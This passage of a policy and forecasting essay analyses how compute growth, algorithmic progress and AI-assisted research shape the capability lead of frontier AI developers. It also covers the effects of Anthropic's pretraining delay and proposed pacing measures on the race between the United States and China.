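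Epoch AI's main counterexample to its own forecast was Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days with over 100,000 H100s. The essay gives one to two years as typical for a data centre of that size. But xAI's next data centre, Colossus 2, fits the forecast. According to Epoch AI's list, it had no capacity at the end of February 2025 and was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. That is 16 months, a year longer than Colossus took, for about 11 times the compute (calculated). This is only one comparison, and the first part of Colossus 2 was running within eight months.

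The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year (calculated). The June list shows no new record between July 2026 and October 2027, then three within about three months. The last of these, Hyperion, would come only three or four months later than the past trend implies (calculated), so the gap is weak evidence of a slowdown.

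The essay underestimated how fast OpenAI's spending would grow in the short term. Its 2.2x rate was based on annual compute spending rising from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

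OpenAI's plans imply a modest slowdown. The company expects data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI takes 12 gigawatts as an example, which would mean capacity growing 2.5x a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Capacity roughly tripled in each of the two years up to 2025. Compute growth would fall from about 4x to 3.3x a year, and a compute ratio of 8 would be worth a lead of 21 months instead of 18 (calculated).

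At $50 billion a gigawatt, a trillion dollars pays for 20 gigawatts. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and kept growing 2.5x a year, it would have 20 by the middle of 2028 (calculated), well before even the essay's date of about 2030. Some of the difference comes from how compute is valued, since at the same price OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would already have been worth up to $95 billion. The plan could also be delayed. Microsoft has already cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

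The world's total compute gives clearer evidence of slowing. Epoch AI had estimated that it grew about 3.3x a year since 2022, but by November 2026 it put growth over the past year at 2.6x. If these figures describe the same stock, a ratio of 8 against that stock is now worth a backward lag of about 23 months, up from 21 a year ago. The lag would reach 26 months if growth stayed at 2.6x (calculated).

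This slowdown may be temporary. Sales of new compute have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, and Epoch AI found some signs of growth slowing further, though they were not statistically significant. They may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin, which had not yet added to its sales by July. But Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's quarterly revenue also doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

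Spending on data centres was still accelerating in the third quarter, when Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. But their combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, and it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. Further growth will depend more on borrowing because the companies are running out of their own money to spend.

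Investors became more cautious in the same months. The PHLX index of chip shares fell by a quarter in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall on 5 November partly to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices don't stop data centres already under construction, so any effect on compute would come later.

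Local opposition is a limit specific to the United States. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Developers can still build elsewhere, including abroad. Epoch AI's list shows an OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates growing to 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

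The research firm TrendForce expects growth in capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies to slow from 106% in 2026, when spending would reach $957 billion, to 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had earlier forecast 50% growth for 2027. If a dollar keeps buying 30% more compute each year, growth in new compute would fall from about 2.7x in 2026 to 2.1x in 2027. If total compute on both sides settled at that lower rate, a compute ratio of 8 would be worth a lead of 34 months (calculated).

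## What OpenAI's projected compute path implies for capability

A lead in compute is valuable mainly because it brings a lead in what AI systems can do. The two leads can differ in length because better algorithms also raise capability and may reach both sides. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model that links compute growth to capability growth, and uses it to forecast the effect of slower compute growth at OpenAI.

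Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks an AI completes at a given success rate. An AI that completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours has a time horizon of two hours at 50% reliability. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of 3.3x a year (calculated). Compute grew at a similar rate. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute, for example from 4x to 2x a year, halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

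### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency gained from better algorithms, and F is a function that has to be estimated from data. A developer with algorithms three times as efficient needs a third of the compute for the same result.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute, so progress depends on experimental compute, E:

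growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder each further improvement gets as algorithms become better. A improves at a steady rate only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, and they calculate that at today's growth rates most of the adjustment to this rate takes only months. If E stopped growing, A would keep rising for a while, but progress would fade. In some other models, progress depends on the amount of compute, so it would continue.

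The last ingredient is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. They estimate this elasticity, γ, at 0.454, which means that ten times as much effective compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long (calculated). If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, everything combines into one line:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

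Under the estimates above, if compute grows 4x a year, the time horizon grows 3.4x a year and doubles every 6.8 months (calculated). This is close to the seven months that METR measured.

The result depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant because compute and time horizon both grew steadily, which could not have happened if γ had been changing. They can't guarantee that γ will stay constant after 2025.

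### The test on Llama and Qwen models

To check whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models that share algorithms but differ in size, such as those within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred time horizons from benchmark scores and also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points.

If γ is constant, each family's results on a benchmark lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and all the lines have the same slope. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within these groups (an R² of 0.906). The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could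 have reached the same training error, which raised the R² to 0.949.

The paper calls the evidence broadly consistent with its theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families. The evidence also supports only the first equation, since models with identical algorithms can show how capability rises with compute but not whether algorithms would improve more slowly if compute growth slowed.

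### The forecast to 2033 and beyond

The forecast starts from OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the amount of compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 level. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. OpenAI's later plan for data centres in 2027 implies compute growth of about 3.3x, which fits the early part of that path.

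AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after 2028.

The delays could be longer still if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grows, the fit improved slightly (R² of 0.972) and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

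The dates also give a rough idea of how much the leader's progress slows. A milestone that was one to two years beyond 2028 on the old trend is now five to six years beyond it, so progress after 2028 is between a sixth and two-fifths of its former speed. If the follower slowed by the same proportion on the same date, a compute ratio that used to be worth a 10-month lead would eventually be worth 25 to 60 months. All these figures are calculated from the published dates, and the range is wide because those dates are whole years.

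### A ratio of eight in effective compute

Whitfill and colleagues don't calculate leads between developers, so the leads here are all calculated from their framework. Suppose that the leader has eight times the follower's compute and that both use equally good algorithms on any given date. Then the ratio of effective compute is also 8. But effective compute grows faster than compute, so the leader passed the follower's present level more recently:

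lead in capability = ln(R) ÷ (growth rate of compute + growth rate of algorithms)

If compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year. An 8x compute ratio is then worth a lead of ln 8 / ln 12 = 2.08 / 2.48 = 0.84 years, or about 10 months, compared with 18 months for compute alone. The elasticity γ determines how much longer the leader's tasks are (2.6 times, at γ = 0.454), but not how much earlier the leader reached the follower's level.

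| Compute growth | Algorithmic growth | Growth of effective compute | Worth of a ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 3x a year | 12x a year | 10 months |
| 2x a year | 3x a year | 6x a year | 14 months |
| 2x a year | 1.7x a year | 3.5x a year | 20 months |

If compute growth slows to 2x, the lead lengthens to 14 months when algorithms keep improving at the same pace. It doubles to exactly 20 months when their growth rate halves too, which is the result that Whitfill and colleagues' main model implies (last row). As with compute alone, the backward lag reaches the figures in the lower rows only gradually, taking 20 months in the last row.

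The result changes if each side slows only when it reaches a certain size, which might happen because larger projects take longer to build. In the earlier example, the compute ratio would then fall from 8 to 2.8, while the backward lag in compute would stay at 18 months. If both sides share algorithms that keep improving 3x a year, the capability lead falls from 10 months to 7. If algorithmic growth instead halves when the leader slows, the lead rises to about 13 months and then returns to 10.

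The assumed 3x a year for algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x (converted from their growth rates). Across that interval, if compute grows 4x a year, a compute ratio of 8 is worth a lead of between five and 12 months. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense.

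### If the two sides don't share algorithms

A follower that had to discover everything through its own experiments would be 18 months behind, compared with 10 months if algorithms were shared. In the model, the quality of a developer's algorithms eventually depends only on its experimental compute, so a follower 18 months behind in compute is also 18 months behind in algorithms. Its algorithms are then 5.2 times less efficient, and the leader has about 42 times as much effective compute, which is a lead of 18 months (calculated). If both sides' compute growth slowed to 2x a year, the lead without sharing would be 36 months.

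Real followers are probably somewhere in between. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists several ways a follower can learn from the frontier. It can read publications, hear rumours, train on text that a frontier model has written, or study how that model behaves. Just knowing that something is possible can also help.

Their figures for OpenAI and MiniMax show how much this could matter. OpenAI put 9.6% of its $5 billion of research compute in 2024 into final training runs, while MiniMax put in 22.6% of $141 million in the year to September 2025. OpenAI therefore spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs and about 41 times as much on everything else, mainly experiments and synthetic data (calculated). The first ratio matters more if MiniMax can take its methods from others, and the second if it can't. Both ratios compare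 dollars, which may not buy the same amount of compute in each country.

A follower with free access to the leader's methods may still gain less from them. Epoch AI reports that much of the measured progress may come from a few changes that save more compute in larger training runs. If a year's improvements are worth 3x to the leader but only 2x to a follower with an eighth of the compute, the ratio of effective compute rises from 8 to 12, and the lead at 12x annual growth rises from 10 months to 12 (calculated).

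### If research labour keeps algorithms improving

A slowdown makes the ratio worth 14 months or 20, depending on what drives algorithmic progress. In the main model, only experimental compute drives it. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it is simple, and they acknowledge that others contest it. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute.

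They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. In it, labour accounts for an estimated two-thirds or so of the research input at OpenAI, where the staff has grown 1.6x a year. If staff growth continues while the growth rate of compute halves, growth in time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. A 10-month lead would still become 18 months, instead of 20 (calculated), because hiring is too slow to offset much of the slowdown in compute.

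AI labour could grow faster, but in this version of the model, research labour would have to grow about 6.7x a year to fully offset a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x (calculated). It would have to sustain that pace because new ideas get harder to find, so a large one-time gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress only for a while.

Before the sample ended, capability had already shown signs of changing independently of compute. *METR Time Horizons* argues that two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make AI's time horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend. It credits the faster growth in 2024 and 2025 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success. Compute costs did not grow faster than before. But the post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and 2027.

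Epoch AI also found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, arrived. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line. If a new method gives both sides the same one-time gain, the backward lag shortens at first but returns to its old length once the gain is far enough in the past (calculated). Only a lasting change in the pace of progress changes the lead permanently.

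### Faster progress at Anthropic in 2026

The strongest evidence of such a change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. They estimate that the company has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

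The public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

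Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other developers. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can still argue from public models alone for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to defend. METR's main reasons for crediting AI are not public, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

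A compute ratio is worth less time if the speed-up is real and both sides share in it. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace means effective compute grows 144x a year instead of 12x, and a ratio of 8 is worth 5 months instead of 10. For speed-ups across METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x, the same ratio is worth from 9 months down to 3.5 (all calculated).

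A follower that gains nothing from the speed-up falls further behind. If its effective compute keeps growing 12x a year while the leader's grows 144x, catch-up time rises from 10 months to 22 within a year, though the backward lag is then only 11 months. After two years, catch-up time is 34 months and the backward lag is 17 (all calculated). Anthropic clearly thinks secrecy can preserve some of its advantage, since it said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

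These calculations don't show how much of the faster progress would continue if compute growth slowed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be contributing to this progress. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, so if it matters as much as experimental compute, researchers must be working about four to nine times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Because ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report informally.

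An earlier estimate based on code also points to a large effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming each line was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

The main challenge to METR's 80% comes from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but training compute is only part of research compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone would require 3.5 times as much labour,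 but only twice as much if experimental compute also doubled (calculated). Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a direct measurement. Anthropic's total compute spending grew fast enough to allow for the extra compute, but the total doesn't show how much went to experiments.

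If METR is right about AI's share, algorithms could keep improving quickly after compute slows. If compute growth then fell from 4x to 2x, a shared-algorithm lead would lengthen only from five months to six. If Tadepalli is right, algorithms would slow too, and halving their growth rate would bring the lead back to 10 months (all calculated). METR's data can't show which is right, because they come from a year when Anthropic's compute was growing fast. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the slowdown in OpenAI's projections doesn't begin until around 2028.

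## A leader that slows on purpose while the follower continues

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Unlike a developer waiting for a data centre, Anthropic could have gone ahead, but it wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay and that Amodei would extend it if needed.

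*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) takes this figure from the project's simulation of AI progress, which projects when AI will reach certain milestones, given inputs such as compute and the labour of human researchers and AI systems. The figure is the difference between the arrival dates with and without the delay. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

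The delay sets Anthropic back so little because research continues while pretraining waits. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, a run that starts six weeks late can use 17% more compute and 13% more efficient algorithms. The permanent loss is the help the new model would have given Anthropic's researchers in those six weeks. If research ran 5 to 7% slower over that time, Anthropic would lose two to three days (all calculated).

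Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects these waits to matter more, because they apply to every new model.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
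| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Capabilities research capped at 15% of compute from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI | 1 year |

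The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the others come from Lifland. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's takeoff model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

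These figures don't measure how much of its lead over China the United States would lose. If only Anthropic slows, OpenAI and Google can hold the American lead, and Anthropic mainly loses ground to them. If all American companies slow, Chinese companies may slow too, because they would have less to copy.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan models this second effect. In the simplest version, the follower's speed has two parts:

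follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap closes, diffusion contributes less, until the follower progresses only through its own research.

If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower draws level after

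catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

The ratio u = δG₀/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. The follower's speed starts at a + δG₀, falls exponentially at the rate δ, and reaches a when the gap closes. The starting speed is 1 + u times the final speed, so closing the gap takes ln(1 + u)/δ.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and was keeping pace with the leader until the halt. It catches up in 12 months if u is about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies 80% of its initial speed. Diffusion closes the remaining gap at a rate of about 13% a month. The table shows the gap in months of progress at the follower's original speed. All figures are calculated from Gan's formula.

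| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, but closing the rest takes another six. Without diffusion, it would keep its original speed and catch up in six months. If it relied on diffusion alone, it would keep getting closer to the leader but never catch up.

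Gan takes the assumed 12 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses these figures to calculate how much of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. In Gan's fuller model, where growing compute and better AI speed up research, the share is 81% for a lead of six months.

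That share leaves the follower with very little research of its own. In the fuller model, its research is as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, a compute ratio of almost 60 (calculated). Estimates of the actual ratio are far lower. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, puts it at about 9 between the United States and China, and about 3.5 between a leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart.

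Gan also gives results for followers that do more of their own research but are still six months behind and keep pace until the halt. A follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months. At 42% it takes 7.6 months, and at 71%, with no diffusion, it takes six.

In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so at a compute ratio of 9 the follower's own research would run at a third of the leader's speed. By Gan's results, the follower would catch up in about eight or nine months. A ratio of 3.5 would give 53% of the leader's speed and a catch-up time of about seven months (calculated). A catch-up time of a full year is therefore plausible only if Chinese developers get much less out of their compute than American ones do, or if the present lag is longer than six months.

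### A leader that slows without stopping

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In the six-month example, that minimum is a fifth of the leader's original speed. At half speed, the gap, measured in months of progress at the leader's original speed, would shrink from 6 to about 2.2 and stay there, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in about seven months, compared with 12 from the original gap (calculated).

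In the fuller model, the leader can slow down even more sharply. Gan finds that a leader spending half its compute on capabilities research could cut that share to about 0.86% without ever being overtaken. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute going to safety research, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. The minimum is so low because Gan's follower does so little research of its own. If both sides used their compute equally well and a Chinese lab spent half of its compute on capabilities research, an American lab with 3.5 times as much compute would need to spend about 14% of it on capabilities research to keep pace (calculated), just within the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose.

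In the model, policies that slow diffusion give a halted leader more time than policies that slow the growth of the follower's research capacity. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth rate of research capacity, as export controls might, raises it only to 13.3. Less diffusion slows the follower immediately, whereas slower growth has little time to take effect within a year. This result depends on diffusion supplying most of the follower's progress, and the difference would be smaller for a follower that did more research of its own.

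Gan's model treats diffusion as gradual, so it leaves out the theft of a finished AI model, which could close the whole gap at once. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to prevent such a theft. If better security stopped even one, it could protect more of the lead than a six-week delay would give up.

### When compute grows during a pause

So far the follower has started catching up as soon as the leader halts. Gan also considers a pause in which neither side improves its models but both keep adding chips. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower needs to close it. If the follower resumes after 12 months, it catches up in 8.6 months. If it resumes after 24 months, it catches up in 5.7 months.

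Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the follower has four times as many chips and does its own research twice as fast. After two years it has 16 times as many and works four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, because more chips don't speed up diffusion.

A leader's compute keeps growing while it pauses, as the follower's does. Gan describes a case in which the leader waits 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after 12 months and then has nobody to copy. When the leader restarts, it has 64 times as much compute as before the pause and does research eight times as fast at the same level of capability (calculated). Less than four months later, it reaches the final milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field, before the follower does. Without a pause, the same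 progress would have taken it 18 months.

This result favours a leader with far more compute, but it also makes a long pause dangerous to end. The AI Futures Project warns that chips not used for capabilities research during a pause could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The most dangerous period would then be shorter and faster than it would have been without the pause.

### Whether progress follows the growth or the amount of compute

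Under the basic formula for catch-up time, a gap of a given size takes equally long to close whenever the follower starts, as long as its growth rate stays the same. In Gan's model, however, the pace of research depends on how much compute the follower has, so the same gap is worth fewer months as compute grows.

The table applies both rules to a follower that does all its own research and would now need 12 months to reach a halted leader. Under the second rule, Gan's, four times as much research compute doubles the speed of research. Compute grows 4x a year except where noted. Catch-up times are calculated and given in months.

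| Case | If progress follows compute growth | If progress follows the amount of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Follower starts now | 12 | 12 |
| Follower starts after both sides pause for 12 months | 12 | 7 |
| Follower starts after both sides pause for 24 months | 12 | 4 |
| Follower starts now, but compute growth falls to 2x a year | 24 | 14 |
| Follower starts now, but compute stops growing | Never | 17 |

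The choice of rule therefore matters for any slowdown in compute growth, even when no one pauses on purpose. Halving the growth rate doubles the catch-up time under the first rule but adds only two months under the second, because the follower can still make progress with the chips it already has.

The two rules can agree when neither side pauses. If both sides' compute has always grown 4x a year and every step forward is equally hard, both rules give a lag of 18 months for a compute ratio of 8 (calculated). In Gan's fuller model, progress accelerates because AI helps with research, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to as little as 9.9 even if the leader never slows. The rules differ most when capability stops improving while compute keeps growing.

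Past data mostly favour the first rule. AI's time horizon doubled at a fairly steady pace from 2019 to 2025. If compute grew 4x a year over those six years, it grew about 4,000-fold, and the square-root rule would have made research 64 times as fast (calculated). Progress sped up far less than that, so new improvements must have become harder to find. But Gan's model covers a later period, after AI has automated machine learning engineering, so these data are only indirect evidence about it.

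METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits the second rule better, since more compute can run more experiments and more AI researchers. But the finding isn't conclusive, because the first rule would also predict some acceleration if Tadepalli is right that research compute grew faster than before.

A developer whose research compute stopped growing would provide a much clearer test. Steady improvement in its models over several years would support the second rule, while fading progress would support the first. Moonshot AI could become such a case if it loses its rented chips, although it would still learn from other companies. A developer that advanced faster after a long pause than before it would also support the second rule, but less strongly, because the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which the first rule resembles, also predicts a temporary speedup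 after a pause in which compute grew but algorithms did not improve. Anthropic's six weeks are too short to show anything, since Gan's rule predicts a gain in research speed of only about 8% in that time (calculated).

### Whether the United States can afford to slow

In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics called the letter naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks, and that coordinated pacing is possible without the United States losing its lead. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make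 their models safe while training continues. The November essay rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises and accepts Amodei's answer on China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to keep the export controls for the same reason.

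Parrack makes the most detailed case that the United States can slow down on purpose and keep its real advantage intact. Parrack mainly argues that this advantage is a lead of several years in compute, and that the lead of a few months in research matters less. At 3x annual growth, nine times as much compute is worth exactly two years, and at 4x it is worth 19 months (calculated). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly values a tenfold advantage at one to two years.

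Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, almost exactly in line with the square-root rule. An American lab could therefore match a Chinese lab with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. It could also give up part of its lead and regain it later. For deployment, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same absolute amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else.

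A leader can win back its lead through faster research only if the pace of progress depends on how much compute a lab has. If it depends instead on how fast compute grows, two labs with equal growth advance at the same pace, whatever the ratio between them. The leader could still benefit from putting its unused compute into research, but only once. Raising research's share of its compute from 14% to 50% would give it the equivalent of about 11 months of growth at 4x a year (calculated).

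Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of the delay. This is one company's experience, and it's hard to know how many of the problems came from haste. The argument about security is stronger. If China can steal or copy American models, the American lead isn't real, and racing ahead would mostly give it better models to steal.

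Parrack considers three ways the case could fail. The first is that China could pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, as in *AI 2027*. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of that is about 80% of OpenAI's total compute at the time (calculated). If China pooled its compute, no American lab could match the Chinese research project using only a small fraction of its own chips. There is little sign of such pooling so far.

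Export controls could also fail while the United States was holding back. If China doubled its compute, the American lead in compute would shrink from 24 months to 16 at 3x annual growth (calculated). The United States could also lose its lead by accident. Gan's case of the 36-month wait suggests that a leader with far more compute could recover, but that leader's research was more than seven times as productive as the follower's. At Parrack's ratio of 1.9, a leader would have much less room for a mistake.

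Other critics see the lead itself as the best protection. An older essay, Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because two sides in a close race would abandon caution. On this view, a leader should save its lead for the most dangerous stage of development. Halting and later resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder to Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, who is more open to adjusting the speed of development as risks change. Fudan University summarises a report that objects to a halt by a single lab because that lab would fall behind its competitors without making AI safer. The report supports a pause only if frontier labs in several countries stop together and others can verify it.

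The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The same effect lengthens the catch-up time in Gan's model. But it gives the United States a year or so at most, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He therefore wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible while the government seeks an agreement with China. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

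That plan requires the United States to know how close China is. The AI Futures Project says American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But in Gan's model, a leader that slows as much as it can without being overtaken ends up with almost no catch-up time left. The leader would have to speed up well before that point to have time to react to an unexpected Chinese advance.

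## The measured lag of Chinese models since 2023

Whether the United States can safely slow down depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Chinese training compute has grown more slowly than the rest of the world's, so the lag should have grown if it depended on compute alone. So far it has risen and fallen without a clear trend.

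### How to read a lag from an index

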